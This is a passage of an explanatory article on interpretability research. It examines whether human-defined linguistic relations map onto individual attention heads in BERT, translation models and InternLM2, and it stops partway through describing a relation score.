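# How human-defined linguistic relations map onto attention heads in language models

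## Attention heads, linguistic relations and the ways they can correspond

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Inside a transformer, small components called attention heads work in parallel to move information between words. Each head selects earlier tokens and copies transformed information from them. Even a small model has many heads. The standard version of BERT, an early and much-studied model, has 144, arranged in 12 layers of 12.

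Linguists label relations between words, such as subject and verb, object and verb, or part and whole (a wheel and a car). Since about 2019, researchers have been testing whether particular attention heads correspond to particular relations. Some do to a degree, but researchers usually find that several heads are involved in one relation and one head is involved in several relations. Ren, Guo and colleagues called this a many-to-many mapping in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (2024), a study of InternLM2. How much this finding means depends on what a head does, what counts as a relation, and how a researcher decides that the two match.

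### What a head computes

Take the sentence "The dog chased the cat from the room". At each point in the model's processing, every token has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts out as an encoding of the token itself and which every layer reads and adds to. Consider one head working at the position of "cat". It multiplies the vector for "cat" by a learned matrix W_Q to get a query. It multiplies the vectors of all the tokens so far by a second matrix, W_K, to get a key for each. The dot product of the query with a key is a matching score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights:

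αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Here i is the position that reads ("cat"), j is a position it might read from, m runs over all available positions, and d is the number of entries in a query. The weights are positive and add up to one. If the entries of queries and keys are independent with variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products push the softmax into a region where the model hardly learns, so they divided them by √d.

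Suppose the scaled scores from "cat" are 3 for "chased", 1 for "dog", 1 for "cat" itself and 0 for each "the". The exponentials are 20.1, 2.7, 2.7, 1 and 1, which add up to 27.5. So "chased" gets 73% of the attention, "dog" and "cat" about 10% each, and each "the" just under 4%.

The head then passes each token's vector xⱼ through two more matrices, W_V and W_O, takes the weighted sum Σⱼ αᵢⱼ xⱼ W_V W_O, and adds the result to the residual stream of "cat". With these weights, most of the result comes from "chased". Later layers could use it to represent this cat as something that was chased.

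Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that these two halves are separable. The query-key (QK) circuit, W_Q W_Kᵀ, determines which tokens the head attends to, and the output-value (OV) circuit, W_V W_O, determines what the head writes once it attends to a token. They also showed that the heads in a layer add their outputs to the residual stream independently, which makes it reasonable to count and compare heads as separate units. The original transformer paper instead describes stacking the outputs of all the heads and multiplying by one big matrix, but the arithmetic is the same.

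A model that generates text from left to right lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. In English the subject usually comes before its verb, so a head that links the two must attend from the verb back to the subject. In "the dog chased the cat", that means from "chased" to "dog". The object usually comes after the verb, so a head that links them must attend from the object back to the verb, here from "cat" to "chased". BERT's heads can attend in either direction because it processes a whole passage at once.

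### Dependencies and triplets

The first kind of relation in these studies is the grammatical dependency. de Marneffe, Manning and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Dependencies*, define it as a binary, asymmetrical relation: one word, the governor, is the main word of a phrase, and the other, the dependent, belongs to that phrase. (Linguists call the governor the "head", which would cause endless confusion here.) Their scheme, Universal Dependencies or UD, is the most widely used one across languages. It links the words of the example like this:

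| Dependent | Relation | Governor |
|---|---|---|
| dog | subject (nsubj) | chased |
| cat | object (obj) | chased |
| room | oblique modifier (obl) | chased |
| from | case marker (case) | room |
| the (three times) | determiner (det) | dog, cat, room |

Version 2 of Universal Dependencies (UD) has 37 such relations. Some of the decisions behind them are conventions, as the scheme's maintainers openly acknowledge. In "has arrived", UD makes "arrived" the governor and "has" the dependent, but its guidelines, Universal Dependencies' *Syntax*, note that many other dependency grammars do the reverse. When a sentence joins several verbs with "and", UD regards them as equals, but its tree format can't express that, so the first verb becomes the governor by convention. For the Swedish verb meaning "began", which is partway between a main verb and an auxiliary, de Marneffe and colleagues concede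 that annotators have to make a "somewhat arbitrary choice". An attention head that departs from the labels may therefore still be following a grammatical pattern. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) reports an example of this. In possessives such as "the army's destruction", one BERT head picked out the "'s" where the annotators had picked out the noun before it.

The second kind is the semantic or lexical relation, which researchers write as a triplet, such as (wheel, part-of, car) or (France, capital, Paris). Ren and colleagues write dependencies in the same form, so the object in the example becomes (chased, obj, cat). Despite the shared notation, the two kinds differ. A dependency holds between two positions in one sentence, and "cat" could be the subject of the next one, while a wheel is part of a car whether or not anyone mentions either. When a model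 completes "The capital of France is", the text contains no "Paris" to attend to. A dependency can therefore show up in where a head attends, but a fact like this one has to show up in the output of some part of the model.

### The relation-by-head table

Put relations in rows and heads in columns, and fill each cell with a relation score, meaning any number that expresses how strongly that head matches that relation. Every study defines its own score. For BERT and the full UD scheme, the table would have 37 × 144 = 5,328 cells. An invented one with twelve is enough to show the main difficulty:

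| | Head A | Head B | Head C | Head D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| subject | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| object | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| part-of | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.31 |

The same model can produce different mappings depending on the score a researcher requires to count a head as representing a relation. If the score must be above 0.5, subject maps to head A, object to head B and part-of to head C, while head D represents none of these relations. This mapping is one-to-one. If the threshold is lowered to 0.3, subject maps to heads A and B, object to A, B and D, and part-of to C and D. Three of the four heads now represent two relations each, so the mapping is many-to-many. If the threshold is raised to 0.6, part-of has no head at all.

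Removing the threshold doesn't help much. If the researcher reports the best head for each relation, every relation gets exactly one head by construction. Reporting the best relation for each head instead assigns exactly one relation to every head, and object is matched with both B and D.

Scores can also mislead. A score of 0.34 is usually an average over many sentences. It might come from a head that slightly favours objects in every sentence, or from one that tracks them almost perfectly in a third of sentences and ignores them in the rest. Scores for different relations are not always comparable either, because some relations are much easier to get right by accident. In the newspaper text that Clark and colleagues used, the rule "pick the previous word" finds the governor of a particle, such as the "up" in "gave up", 91.4% of the time. Any head that attends to the previous word would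 score very well on that relation, so a head's score needs to be compared with that of the simple rule.

### Three kinds of evidence

The oldest way to fill in the table is to look at where heads attend. Clark and colleagues treated each head as a classifier that needs no training: for each word, the head's predicted partner in the relation is the other word that receives the most attention. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) still uses a version of this method on GPT-2-type models, taking the stronger of the two directions of attention between a pair of words.

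Attention weights are a poor guide to a token's influence. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that very different attention patterns could yield equivalent predictions. Part of the reason, as *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) argued, is that the weight αᵢⱼ leaves out the vector it multiplies, and a large weight on a tiny vector has almost no effect. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, accounted for the vector's direction as well as its size. They measure a token's contribution to a layer's output as the product of its attention weight, the length of its transformed vector relative to the output, and the cosine of the angle between that vector and the output. They then deleted tokens in the order that each measure ranked them and checked how much the predictions of four models suffered. Raw attention weights were the worst guide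 to which tokens mattered, and the full product was the best. The standard example is the first token of a text, which receives a great deal of attention but contributes very little. In BERT, the marker that separates passages similarly receives over half of all attention in layers 6 to 10. Clark and colleagues suspected that heads attend to it when their usual function does not apply.

Researchers can also look at what a head writes. In its last step, the model multiplies the residual stream by an "unembedding" matrix to get a score, or logit, for each word in the vocabulary. Multiplying one head's output by the same matrix shows which words that head promotes, and the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) treats this technique as standard. If a head attends to "France" and its output promotes "Paris", it looks like a country-to-capital head.

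This ignores everything that happens afterwards in the model. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that the logit lens, the best-known form of the technique, shows what information is present at a layer, which may differ from what the model goes on to use. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, demonstrate the problem in a four-layer model, where six later heads together erased about 91% of what one early head had written. Read directly, the early head's output seemed to favour "bottom" over "top" as the next word in "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". But it seemed to favour "bottom" just as much when the researchers fed that head unrelated text, so the apparent preference did not depend on the sentence.

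A second problem is probably worse for grammatical relations than for facts. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) stresses that many components affect the output only through later components, often by helping a later QK circuit attend to the right token. A head that marks "cat" as an object may not promote any particular word, so its output could look like noise in the vocabulary and still be essential.

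Ablation tests more directly whether a model uses a head, by disabling the head and measuring what gets worse. A researcher can set the head's output to zero, or replace it with its average or with what the head produced on some unrelated text. The choice affects the result. For example, Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that zeroing a head can disturb the scaling that the model applies to its residual stream, sometimes enough to raise the score of the correct word.

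The bigger difficulty is that when part of a model is ablated, other components compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported this for whole attention layers, and Rushing and Nanda then found it for single heads in several families of models. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct word but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the other components have made up the remaining 0.3. The compensation is usually incomplete and varies a lot between prompts, so there is no fixed correction to apply.

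A well-studied case in GPT-2 small shows how badly this can mislead. After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three heads help the model predict "Mary". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three reduces the model's preference for the right name, initially 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the backups as well causes 1.9 times the sum of the damage from removing each head alone. To find backup heads, they measure each remaining head's ablation effect with the main heads in place and again without them, then look for heads whose effect grows. This separates the known backups from other heads far better than measurements on the intact model do.

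Ablation also doesn't show exactly what a head was doing. If a model handles objects worse without a particular head, that head may have tracked objects, verbs in general, or just word order. Narrowing this down requires comparisons with other relations and other heads.

### What it would take for a category to be a unit

A high relation score means that a head correlates with a label. It is a much stronger claim that the label names a unit of the model's computation, something the model itself handles as one thing. Four tests seem like the right ones to ask for:

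1. The same heads turn up for the relation across different sentences, with different words and different distances between them.
2. The heads are selective. They respond to this relation more than to others, and they beat simple rules such as "attend to the previous word".
3. The heads matter causally. Ablating them damages the handling of this relation more than ablating comparable heads does, after allowing for backups.
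4. No rival grouping describes what the heads do better than the human category does.

Researchers can most easily forget the test against rivals, because a category can pass the other three tests and still fail this one. For example, a head that always attends to the nearest verb on the left would find the governor of most objects in ordinary English. It would score better on objects than on subjects, and ablating it would make the model worse at handling objects. But "object" would be the wrong label for this head, because it would attend to the wrong verb whenever another verb came between an object and its governor.

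Such rivals are plausible. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) measured how accurately a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors, could reconstruct each dependency. Accuracy varied widely between relations, depending on how far apart the two words usually are and, largely separately, on how varied the relation's governors are. Neither distance nor governor variety is part of the definition of a subject or an object. The result is only indirect evidence about heads, because the probe was trained on vectors, but it suggests that a model may not handle "subject" as a single relation if short, predictable cases behave so differently from long, unusual ones.

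### Two readings of a shared head

If the measurements are sound and heads do serve several relations, the human-defined relations may not be mutually exclusive for the model, as Ren and colleagues suggested. On this reading, the rows of the table are wrong. The model has its own categories, which overlap with the linguist's but don't match them, and a head looks shared because one of the model's categories covers parts of two human ones. The head that attends to the nearest verb would be an example. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) provides some support for this reading. It found heads that improved translation across different relations, languages and grammatical phenomena, and inferred that these heads' outputs have some component in common, though it left the nature of that component for later work.

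The other reading is that heads are the wrong units to count, because a single head may be too big a unit. Some heads are polysemantic, meaning that they do several unrelated jobs depending on the input. The attention superposition hypothesis holds that models have more attention operations than heads and spread these operations over shared heads. Surveys such as Zheng, Wang and colleagues' *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (2024) sort heads under names like "syntactic head" and "duplicate head", which is convenient if each head has one main job.

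Relations that share a head do not necessarily belong to one category, as an example from Elhage and colleagues shows. In a one-layer model, a single head can raise the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Because its QK and OV circuits work separately, it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The head serves both idioms, with some errors, but that is no reason to put them in one category.

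A single head can also be too small a unit. Sometimes one head copies information from one token to a second, and a head in a later layer copies it from there to a third. Elhage and colleagues describe such a pair as acting "more like a single unit". Some relations may also depend mainly on parts of the model other than attention. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found that agreement, such as the match between a singular subject and its verb, mainly recruits units in the MLP layers, which process each token separately. Links that tend to span longer distances, such as the one between a question word and the gap it fills, mainly recruit attention.

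The relation-by-head table can't distinguish these readings, since both predict several high scores within a single row and within a single column. If the rows (the linguistic relations) are wrong, replacing "subject" and "object" with something like "nearest verb" should make the same heads look more specialised. If the columns (the heads) are wrong, splitting heads into smaller parts or grouping them into larger ones should give a clearer match with the linguist's existing labels. Both readings could be true of the same model, and even of the same head.

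## BERT: relations split between heads and heads shared by relations

In June 2019 Clark and colleagues tested all 144 heads of the standard English BERT on newspaper sentences annotated with Stanford Dependencies, the scheme from which UD developed. BERT splits about 8% of the words in this text into pieces, so they first converted attention between pieces into attention between words. They added up the weights on the pieces of a word that receives attention, and averaged over the pieces of a word that attends. They then took the most-attended word as the head's prediction and scored each head in both directions, from dependent to governor and from governor to dependent. As a baseline they used the best fixed offset for each relation, such as "the governor is always the next word". These are some of the results, where 8-10 means the tenth head in the eighth layer:

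| Relation | Example (dependent, governor) | Best head | Accuracy | Fixed offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| determiner | the, dog | 8-11 | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| direct object | cat, chased | 8-10 | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| subject | dog, chased | 8-2 | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| passive auxiliary | was, chased | 4-10 | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| auxiliary | has, chased | 4-10 | 81.1% | 71.5% |
| adjective modifier | green, economy | 4-10 | 75.6% | 68.3% |
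| noun in a compound | stock, market | 4-10 | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| all relations together | | 7-6 | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The object result is striking because BERT is trained without grammatical labels, only to predict hidden words and whether one passage follows another. Clark and colleagues concluded that particular heads specialise in particular relations, but that no single head does well at syntax overall.

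Their table also contains early evidence of sharing. It lists the best head for each of 14 relations, but only nine different heads appear. Head 4-10 is the best for four of the relations, and in all four the dependent usually comes shortly before the word it belongs to. For compounds, 4-10 beats the next-word rule by just 0.2 points, so that result is no evidence that the head tracks anything beyond position. But 4-10 can't simply be a next-word head, because it finds the governor of a passive auxiliary twice as often as the next-word rule does.

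To see how much the heads capture together, Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier that predicts each word's governor from a weighted combination of all the heads. It was right for 61% of words. Accuracy rose to 77% when the weights could also depend on the two words involved, so that the classifier could, for example, rely on the determiner head for "the" and "cat". A classifier that used only the words and the distance between them reached 58%. BERT's attention therefore adds a good deal of syntactic information, spread over many heads.

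### Specialists in other models

A month earlier, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, had studied translation models with 48 heads in the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. They called a head syntactic if its accuracy on a relation was at least 10% higher than that of always guessing the relation's most common relative position. Several heads qualified for the same relation, and some had several functions, such as attending from subjects to verbs and from verbs to objects. In English, both involve attending to the next major word on the right, so a head could do both without distinguishing subjects from objects.

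How well a head tracked a relation depended on the training text. In an English–Russian model trained on a standard translation dataset, the best head at attending from verbs to subjects was right 45% of the time, against a baseline of 35%. In a model trained on film subtitles, the best head was right 77% of the time, against a baseline of 45%. Voita and colleagues suspected that this was because subtitles contain far more first- and second-person subjects, so the model has to track more closely who the subject is.

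They then removed heads by multiplying each head's output by a gate, adding a penalty for open gates, and continuing training. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, by only 0.15 points from the full model's score of about 30. Heads with recognisable functions were removed last. As fewer heads remained, some functions moved to other heads, and positional heads began to track dependencies as well. The relations had not become any more alike, so these heads probably took on more functions because too few heads were left. This fits the attention superposition hypothesis, but it doesn't establish that a shortage of heads also explains sharing in a full-sized model, since the remaining heads kept learning during the removal.

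In November 2019, Htut, Phang and colleagues tested larger models with 384 heads each in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* They counted a prediction as correct if the two words were linked in either direction. The best heads in the larger BERT found objects 86.4% of the time (against 40.5% for the best fixed position), subjects 60.7% (40.4%) and adjective modifiers 84.0% (78.7%). In a BERT with random weights, no head got above 17% on any of these three relations, so the patterns come from training rather than the architecture.

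They also tested RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was trained for longer on more data and does better on many language tasks. Its best heads matched the labels less well, at 69.3% for objects and 74.4% for determiners, compared with 96.3% for determiners in BERT. A model can evidently get better at language tasks without its heads matching linguists' relations more closely.

When Htut and colleagues built a complete dependency tree from each head's attention, even the best trees were not much better than a chain in which every word attaches to its neighbour. Further training on another task changed little overall. The biggest apparent change was for clausal subjects, as in "What she said surprised me", where accuracy rose from 48.1% to 63.0% after training on a task about whether one sentence implies another. All the reported percentages for this relation are multiples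 of 1/27, so the test set may have had only 27 examples, in which case the improvement amounts to four examples.

### Splitting a relation between heads

Reporting the best head for each relation hides any relation that several heads divide between them. Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček (2020), in *Universal Dependencies According to BERT*, looked for such divisions by combining heads. Their relation score, dependency accuracy, formalises the earlier measure:

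DepAcc(l, d, A) = |{(i, j) ∈ E(l, d) : j = argmax A[i]}| / |E(l, d)|

E(l, d) is the set of word pairs that the annotators linked with relation l, taken in direction d. A is a head's table of attention weights between words, and A[i] is the row of weights from word i. If a text contains 100 subjects and the verb's largest weight falls on its subject in 63 cases, the head's accuracy for subjects in the verb-to-subject direction is 0.63.

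For each relation and direction, they then chose a small group of heads, or ensemble:

1. Rank all heads by their accuracy on a set of annotated sentences, and start with the best.
2. Take the next head, average its attention weights with those of the heads already chosen, and keep it if the averaged weights are more accurate.
3. Once the ensemble has four heads, let a new head replace one of them if that raises accuracy further.

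Averaging helps if heads cover different cases. Head 9 in layer 3 found the noun that an adjective modifies when it was at most two positions away, while head 10 in layer 7 found it when it was further away, as with "stable" in "a stable, green economy". Similarly, head 9 in layer 7 handled objects at shorter distances, and head 8 in layer 3 handled those at longer ones. The two short-distance heads are probably the ones that Clark and colleagues found best for these relations and called 4-10 and 8-10. The layer and head numbers all differ by exactly one, as they would if only one group counted from zero.

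These are the results on a separate set of English sentences, in the direction that worked better with four heads:

| Relation | Attention from | Fixed position | Best head | Up to four heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| subject | verb | 45.8% | 62.7% | 76.0% |
| noun modifier | governor | 25.4% | 41.5% | 54.7% |
| object | object | 39.2% | 84.9% | 89.3% |
| adjective modifier | adjective | 78.3% | 90.6% | 93.8% |
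| determiner | determiner | 56.5% | 95.2% | 97.2% |

Adding heads raises accuracy a lot for subjects but only slightly for determiners, where one head already finds nearly all of them. The gain for subjects depends on the direction of attention, and when the subject attends to the verb, accuracy rises only from 56.2% to 57.8%. For most relations, two heads give nearly all of the benefit.

The procedure has little room to overfit because it only selects heads and learns no weights. For relations that don't involve clauses, ten annotated sentences were enough to choose ensembles that beat the positional baseline. The division by distance has weaker support. Limisiewicz and colleagues illustrate it with example sentences but don't report each head's accuracy at each distance, so it is hard to tell how consistent the division is. If the heads do divide this way, "adjective modifier" is too broad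 a description of either one, because linguists use that label for both near and distant adjectives.

### Sharing a head between relations

Limisiewicz and colleagues next used the ensembles to build whole dependency trees. For each of 12 relations, they averaged the weights within each ensemble and combined the two directions. For each pair of words, they kept the highest value from any relation, with that relation's label. A standard algorithm, given the correct main word of the sentence, then found the tree with the highest total weight. They evaluated the trees by unlabelled attachment score (UAS), the percentage of words attached to the correct governor, regardless of the label.

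With one head for each relation and direction, the trees scored 37.4, barely above the 35.5 of a simple chain. With up to four heads, they scored 52.0. If the label also had to be right, the score was only 21.7.

With twelve relations, two directions and up to four heads for each, the ensembles could have contained 96 different heads, but they contained only 48. Some ensembles may have had fewer than four heads, which would account for part of the difference. Ensemble size can't explain the overlap in the version with one head each, where the 24 choices included only 15 different heads. Random choices from BERT's 144 heads would give about 22 different ones on average, so heads were shared more than chance would produce.

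In a more revealing version of the experiment, which they don't emphasize, they ignored the relation labels and chose a single ensemble for each direction. The resulting trees used just eight heads and scored 51.2, less than one point below the trees that used 48 heads and 12 relations. Knowing which heads go with which relation is necessary for labelling the links but hardly matters for finding a word's governor.

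This would be expected if some heads perform a more general function that several relations share. To look for such functions, Limisiewicz and colleagues chose ensembles for nine languages in multilingual BERT, one model trained on 104 languages. In every language except Japanese, the dependent-to-governor ensembles for adjective modifiers, auxiliaries and determiners shared heads. The researchers suggest that these heads find the main word of a phrase, whatever the relation. In "the green economy", both "the" and "green" belong to "economy", and in "has arrived", "has" belongs to "arrived". The heads did not favour any part of speech, so their function is broader than finding nouns. The researchers also found similar heads in English BERT.

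Objects and noun modifiers also shared at least one head in every language. An object depends on a verb and a noun modifier on another noun, but in both cases a noun attaches to the word that it completes or describes. The heads for subjects, by contrast, rarely appeared in the ensembles for other relations, and they were often the same across languages. So not every human-defined relation merges into a more general one, and "subject" seems to be one of the better candidates for a category that the model treats separately.

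The "main word of the phrase" explanation is plausible but untested. In English, determiners, auxiliaries and adjectives all come before their governors, so a head that attends to the next content word on the right would produce much the same overlap. French provides some evidence against this simpler rule. Most French adjectives follow their nouns, yet one head in multilingual BERT found the noun for French adjectives and, less reliably, for English, German and Czech ones, which come before the noun. Deciding between the two explanations would require scoring the shared heads on each, using sentences in which the main word of the phrase is not the next content word.

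Position accounts for some of the sharing. In *The heads hypothesis*, Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) tested BERT's heads for several roles at once, including syntactic relations and local attention, meaning attention to nearby tokens. On average, 71% of the syntactic heads were also local heads. Heads for objects tended to attend to preceding tokens and heads for subjects to following ones, in each case the side where the verb usually is.

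They counted a head as having a role if it gave the relevant tokens more than three times the average attention per token. One head in layer 7 had eight of the nine possible roles, which partly reflects how lenient this criterion is. In a passage of 30 tokens the average is 1/30, so a head counts as an object head if it gives objects just over 10% of its attention. It counts even if another word always gets more attention, in which case it would score zero on the most-attended-word test.

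Pande and colleagues also used a significance test to check whether the scores were consistent across passages. It ruled out heads whose average was above the threshold only because of a few extreme passages. But the test still evaluates a head's average score, so a head that tracks a relation in only some passages could pass.

### Changing the annotation

A relation score depends on the annotators' decisions as well as on the head. Limisiewicz and colleagues noticed that BERT's attention departed from UD in systematic ways, and they altered the annotation in three places to match:

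- In "the cat is an animal", UD treats "animal" as the main word. They made "is" the main word and attached "cat" to it.
- In "there is a spoon", UD does not count "there" as an ordinary subject. They did.
- In "apples, oranges and pears", UD attaches both later nouns to "apples". They attached each noun to the one before it.

With these changes, the accuracy of the subject ensemble rose from 70.1% to 76.0%, the figure in the table above. Some improvement is unsurprising, because the changes were chosen after looking at BERT's attention. The positional baseline also rose, from 24.6% to 45.8%, so the ensemble's lead over it shrank from 45.5 points to 30.2. The 24.6% baseline may be an anomaly, since Htut and colleagues got 40.4% from a positional rule on the same sentences with unaltered UD. With their figure as the original baseline, the lead grew from 29.7 points to 30.2. By either calculation,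 the new annotation made subjects easier to find but did not meaningfully increase the heads' advantage over a simple rule.

Accuracy on other relations changed little or fell. The average for relations that don't involve clauses rose from 73.4% to 74.1%, while accuracy for clausal subjects fell from 58.6% to 24.1%. The percentages suggest there were only about 29 clausal subjects, but that still means around ten fewer were identified correctly.

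The annotation scheme can also affect which way a head seems to attend. Clark and colleagues observed that in their best heads, dependents attended to governors in every relation except the object of a preposition. In "from the room", the preposition attended to the noun. Stanford Dependencies makes "from" the governor of "room", but UD makes it the dependent, so under UD the exception disappears even though the head's attention is unchanged.

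Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, compared two complete schemes: UD, which links content words directly, and Surface-Syntactic UD (SUD), which gives function words more prominence. In "the dog has chased the cat from the room", UD makes "chased" the main word and attaches "room" to it. SUD makes "has" the main word, attaches "from" to "chased" and attaches "room" to "from".

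They examined the models' internal vectors, not their heads. They trained probes to transform the word vectors so that the distance between two vectors matched the number of links between the words in the annotated tree, and a vector's length matched the word's depth. They then measured how accurately they could reconstruct each scheme's trees, in 13 languages, from multilingual BERT and from ELMo, an older language model without transformer layers.

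UD trees were easier to recover from both. In BERT, the difference was about 3 points of UAS in layer 7 and 4 points when the probe could use all layers. The difference exceeded 10 points in the best layers for Italian and Japanese, but the results for Basque and Turkish, and to a lesser extent Finnish, favoured SUD.

UD's advantage may only mean that the probe works better on flatter trees, not that BERT's own grammar resembles UD. Kulmizev and colleagues found that the advantage followed tree height, which is the number of links in the longest path from the main word down to any other word. SUD trees are usually taller, and the more height SUD added in a language, the bigger UD's advantage was, with a correlation of 0.82. The exceptions, Basque, Turkish and Finnish, also fit this pattern. They rely on word endings more than on separate function words, so the two schemes give them trees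 of similar height. When Kulmizev and colleagues trained full parsers on the two schemes, with BERT free to adapt, the scores did not differ significantly (89.9 for UD and 89.6 for SUD).

*What does Chinese BERT learn about syntactic knowledge?* (2023) also found little difference between schemes. The same kind of classifier, which combines all heads, found 67.7% of governors under UD and 68.2% under another scheme, CDT. If a model's attention fits two schemes about equally well, a good fit to one of them is weak evidence that the model uses that scheme's categories.

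Results from English don't carry over to every language either. Limisiewicz and colleagues found that in multilingual BERT, ensembles beat the positional baseline by about 21 points on average in languages where the verb comes between subject and object. In Turkish, Korean and Japanese, where the verb comes last, the average lead was only 4 points, and in Korean the ensembles did worse than the baseline. They suspected the model had seen less text in these languages.

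### How the heads form, and what else affects them

Except for the pruning experiment, these studies observed finished models, in which a head could track a relation merely as a by-product of training. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, therefore followed BERT through its training. They took the best head for each relation and calculated the UAS, as in the 2019 measure. The UAS jumped at about the same point in every run, just as the model's prediction error began to fall steeply. Shortly afterwards, the model improved sharply on BLiMP, a benchmark that pairs grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences to cover 67 grammatical phenomena.

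To test whether the first change caused the second, they trained models with an extra term that penalised or rewarded attention between governors and dependents. These are the results after 100,000 steps:

| Training | Prediction error (lower is better) | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| normal | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| syntactic attention penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| syntactic attention rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
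| penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.75 |

The penalty made the model worse at grammar, which is better evidence that BERT benefits from attending along dependencies than any correlation would be. The penalty was the same for every relation, so the result isn't evidence for the individual labels. Many dependencies link neighbouring words, so the penalty must also have suppressed some ordinary local attention.

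Rewarding syntactic attention made the heads follow the annotation more closely, but the model got no better at grammar and much worse at predicting words. This would be strange if the annotated dependencies were exactly the links the model needed. Chen and colleagues think that syntactic attention competes with other useful strategies, and that a model can come to depend on it too early. Across normal training runs with different random seeds, the match between heads and dependencies did not correlate with grammatical ability.

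*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) uses the appearance of these heads as one of two markers of an early stage of training in which specialised heads form rapidly. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, varied the amount of training data instead of the training time, and found that the best head's UAS in small BERT models rose sharply over a particular range of dataset sizes.

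They also analysed a much simpler attention model mathematically, in which each input contains one informative token and the heads can learn different features that identify it. With too little data, the heads can come to differ just by fitting accidents of the sample, without learning any real feature. With more data, they learn the features in order, from strongest to weakest. If BERT behaves similarly, the relations with clear specialist heads may be the ones that leave the strongest statistical traces in text, which may not be the ones that matter most to linguists. The regularity of the text also matters. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* reports that in models trained on normal English, a few heads, mostly in layers 3 and 4, accounted for most of the attention to words such as "the" and "of". When the researchers shuffled these words in the training text, so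 that they no longer predicted the structure around them, this concentration did not develop.

Researchers still use the 2019 search, and have extended its attention measure to decoder models such as Llama 3, Qwen3 and GPT-2 XL. In *Evidence Against Syntactic Encapsulation in Large Language Models*, McGee, Zhang and Blank (2026) used the search to find heads that specialize in any of 43 kinds of dependency in BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 2. A head had to beat the fixed-offset baseline by at least 10 percentage points. They then gave these heads pairs of sentences with the same dependency, plausible in one sentence and implausible in the other. For example, a house can be renovated, but an architect can't. A purely syntactic head should attend equally strongly in both sentences, but in nearly all the cases they tested, attention between the two words was weaker when the meaning was implausible. Even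 the heads that best match a grammatical relation therefore respond to plausibility, which isn't part of the relation's definition.

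## InternLM2: the experiment that reported a many-to-many mapping

Most of the BERT studies measured only where heads attend, but Ren and colleagues also measured what heads output. They studied InternLM2-1.8B, a model that generates text from left to right and has 384 heads in 24 layers of 16. They looked for heads that attend to one word of a relation and promote the other word as a continuation. They reported a many-to-many mapping, in which relations share such heads, but the evidence for it is weaker than the term suggests.

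### From copying to relations

The experiment started from the induction head, a kind of attention head that only copies. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by what it does on a repeated sequence of random tokens. It attends to the token that came after the previous occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head at the second "cat" attends to "sat" and promotes it as the next word. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

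An induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer that copies information about each token into the vector of the next token. For example, the vector of "sat" records that "cat" came before it. The induction head can then search for a token that follows "cat".

Ren and colleagues describe a "semantic induction head", which uses a relation between two words instead of copying. It attends to the first word of a triplet and promotes the last word. For example, "I have a nice pen for writing" contains the triplets (pen, mod, nice) and (pen, Used-for, writing). If the text continues "The pen is", such a head attends to "pen" and promotes "nice". If it continues "I can use it", another head might attend to "pen" and promote "writing". When the relation is a dependency, the first word is the governor and the last word is the dependent.

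They tested this on 1,000 passages from AGENDA, a dataset that pairs scientific abstracts with graphs of the relations between their entities. The graphs use seven relations: Part-of, Compare, Used-for, Feature-of, Hyponym-of (being a kind of something), Evaluate-for and Conjunction. For grammar, they ran an automatic parser on individual sentences and kept three frequent dependencies: subjects, objects and modifiers.

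As a preliminary check, Ren and colleagues trained the kind of classifier that Clark and colleagues had used on BERT, and it found the governor of 52% of words. They concluded that the model understands dependencies well, because random guessing would do far worse. Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, since a classifier in the BERT study reached 58% without using attention. The two studies used different texts, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but without a similar baseline for InternLM2, we can't tell how much attention contributed to the 52%.

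### The relation index, step by step

Ren and colleagues call their relation score the relation index. Take the triplet (chased, obj, cat) in "The dog chased the cat from the room", and a head working at some position after both words have appeared. The calculation goes as follows:

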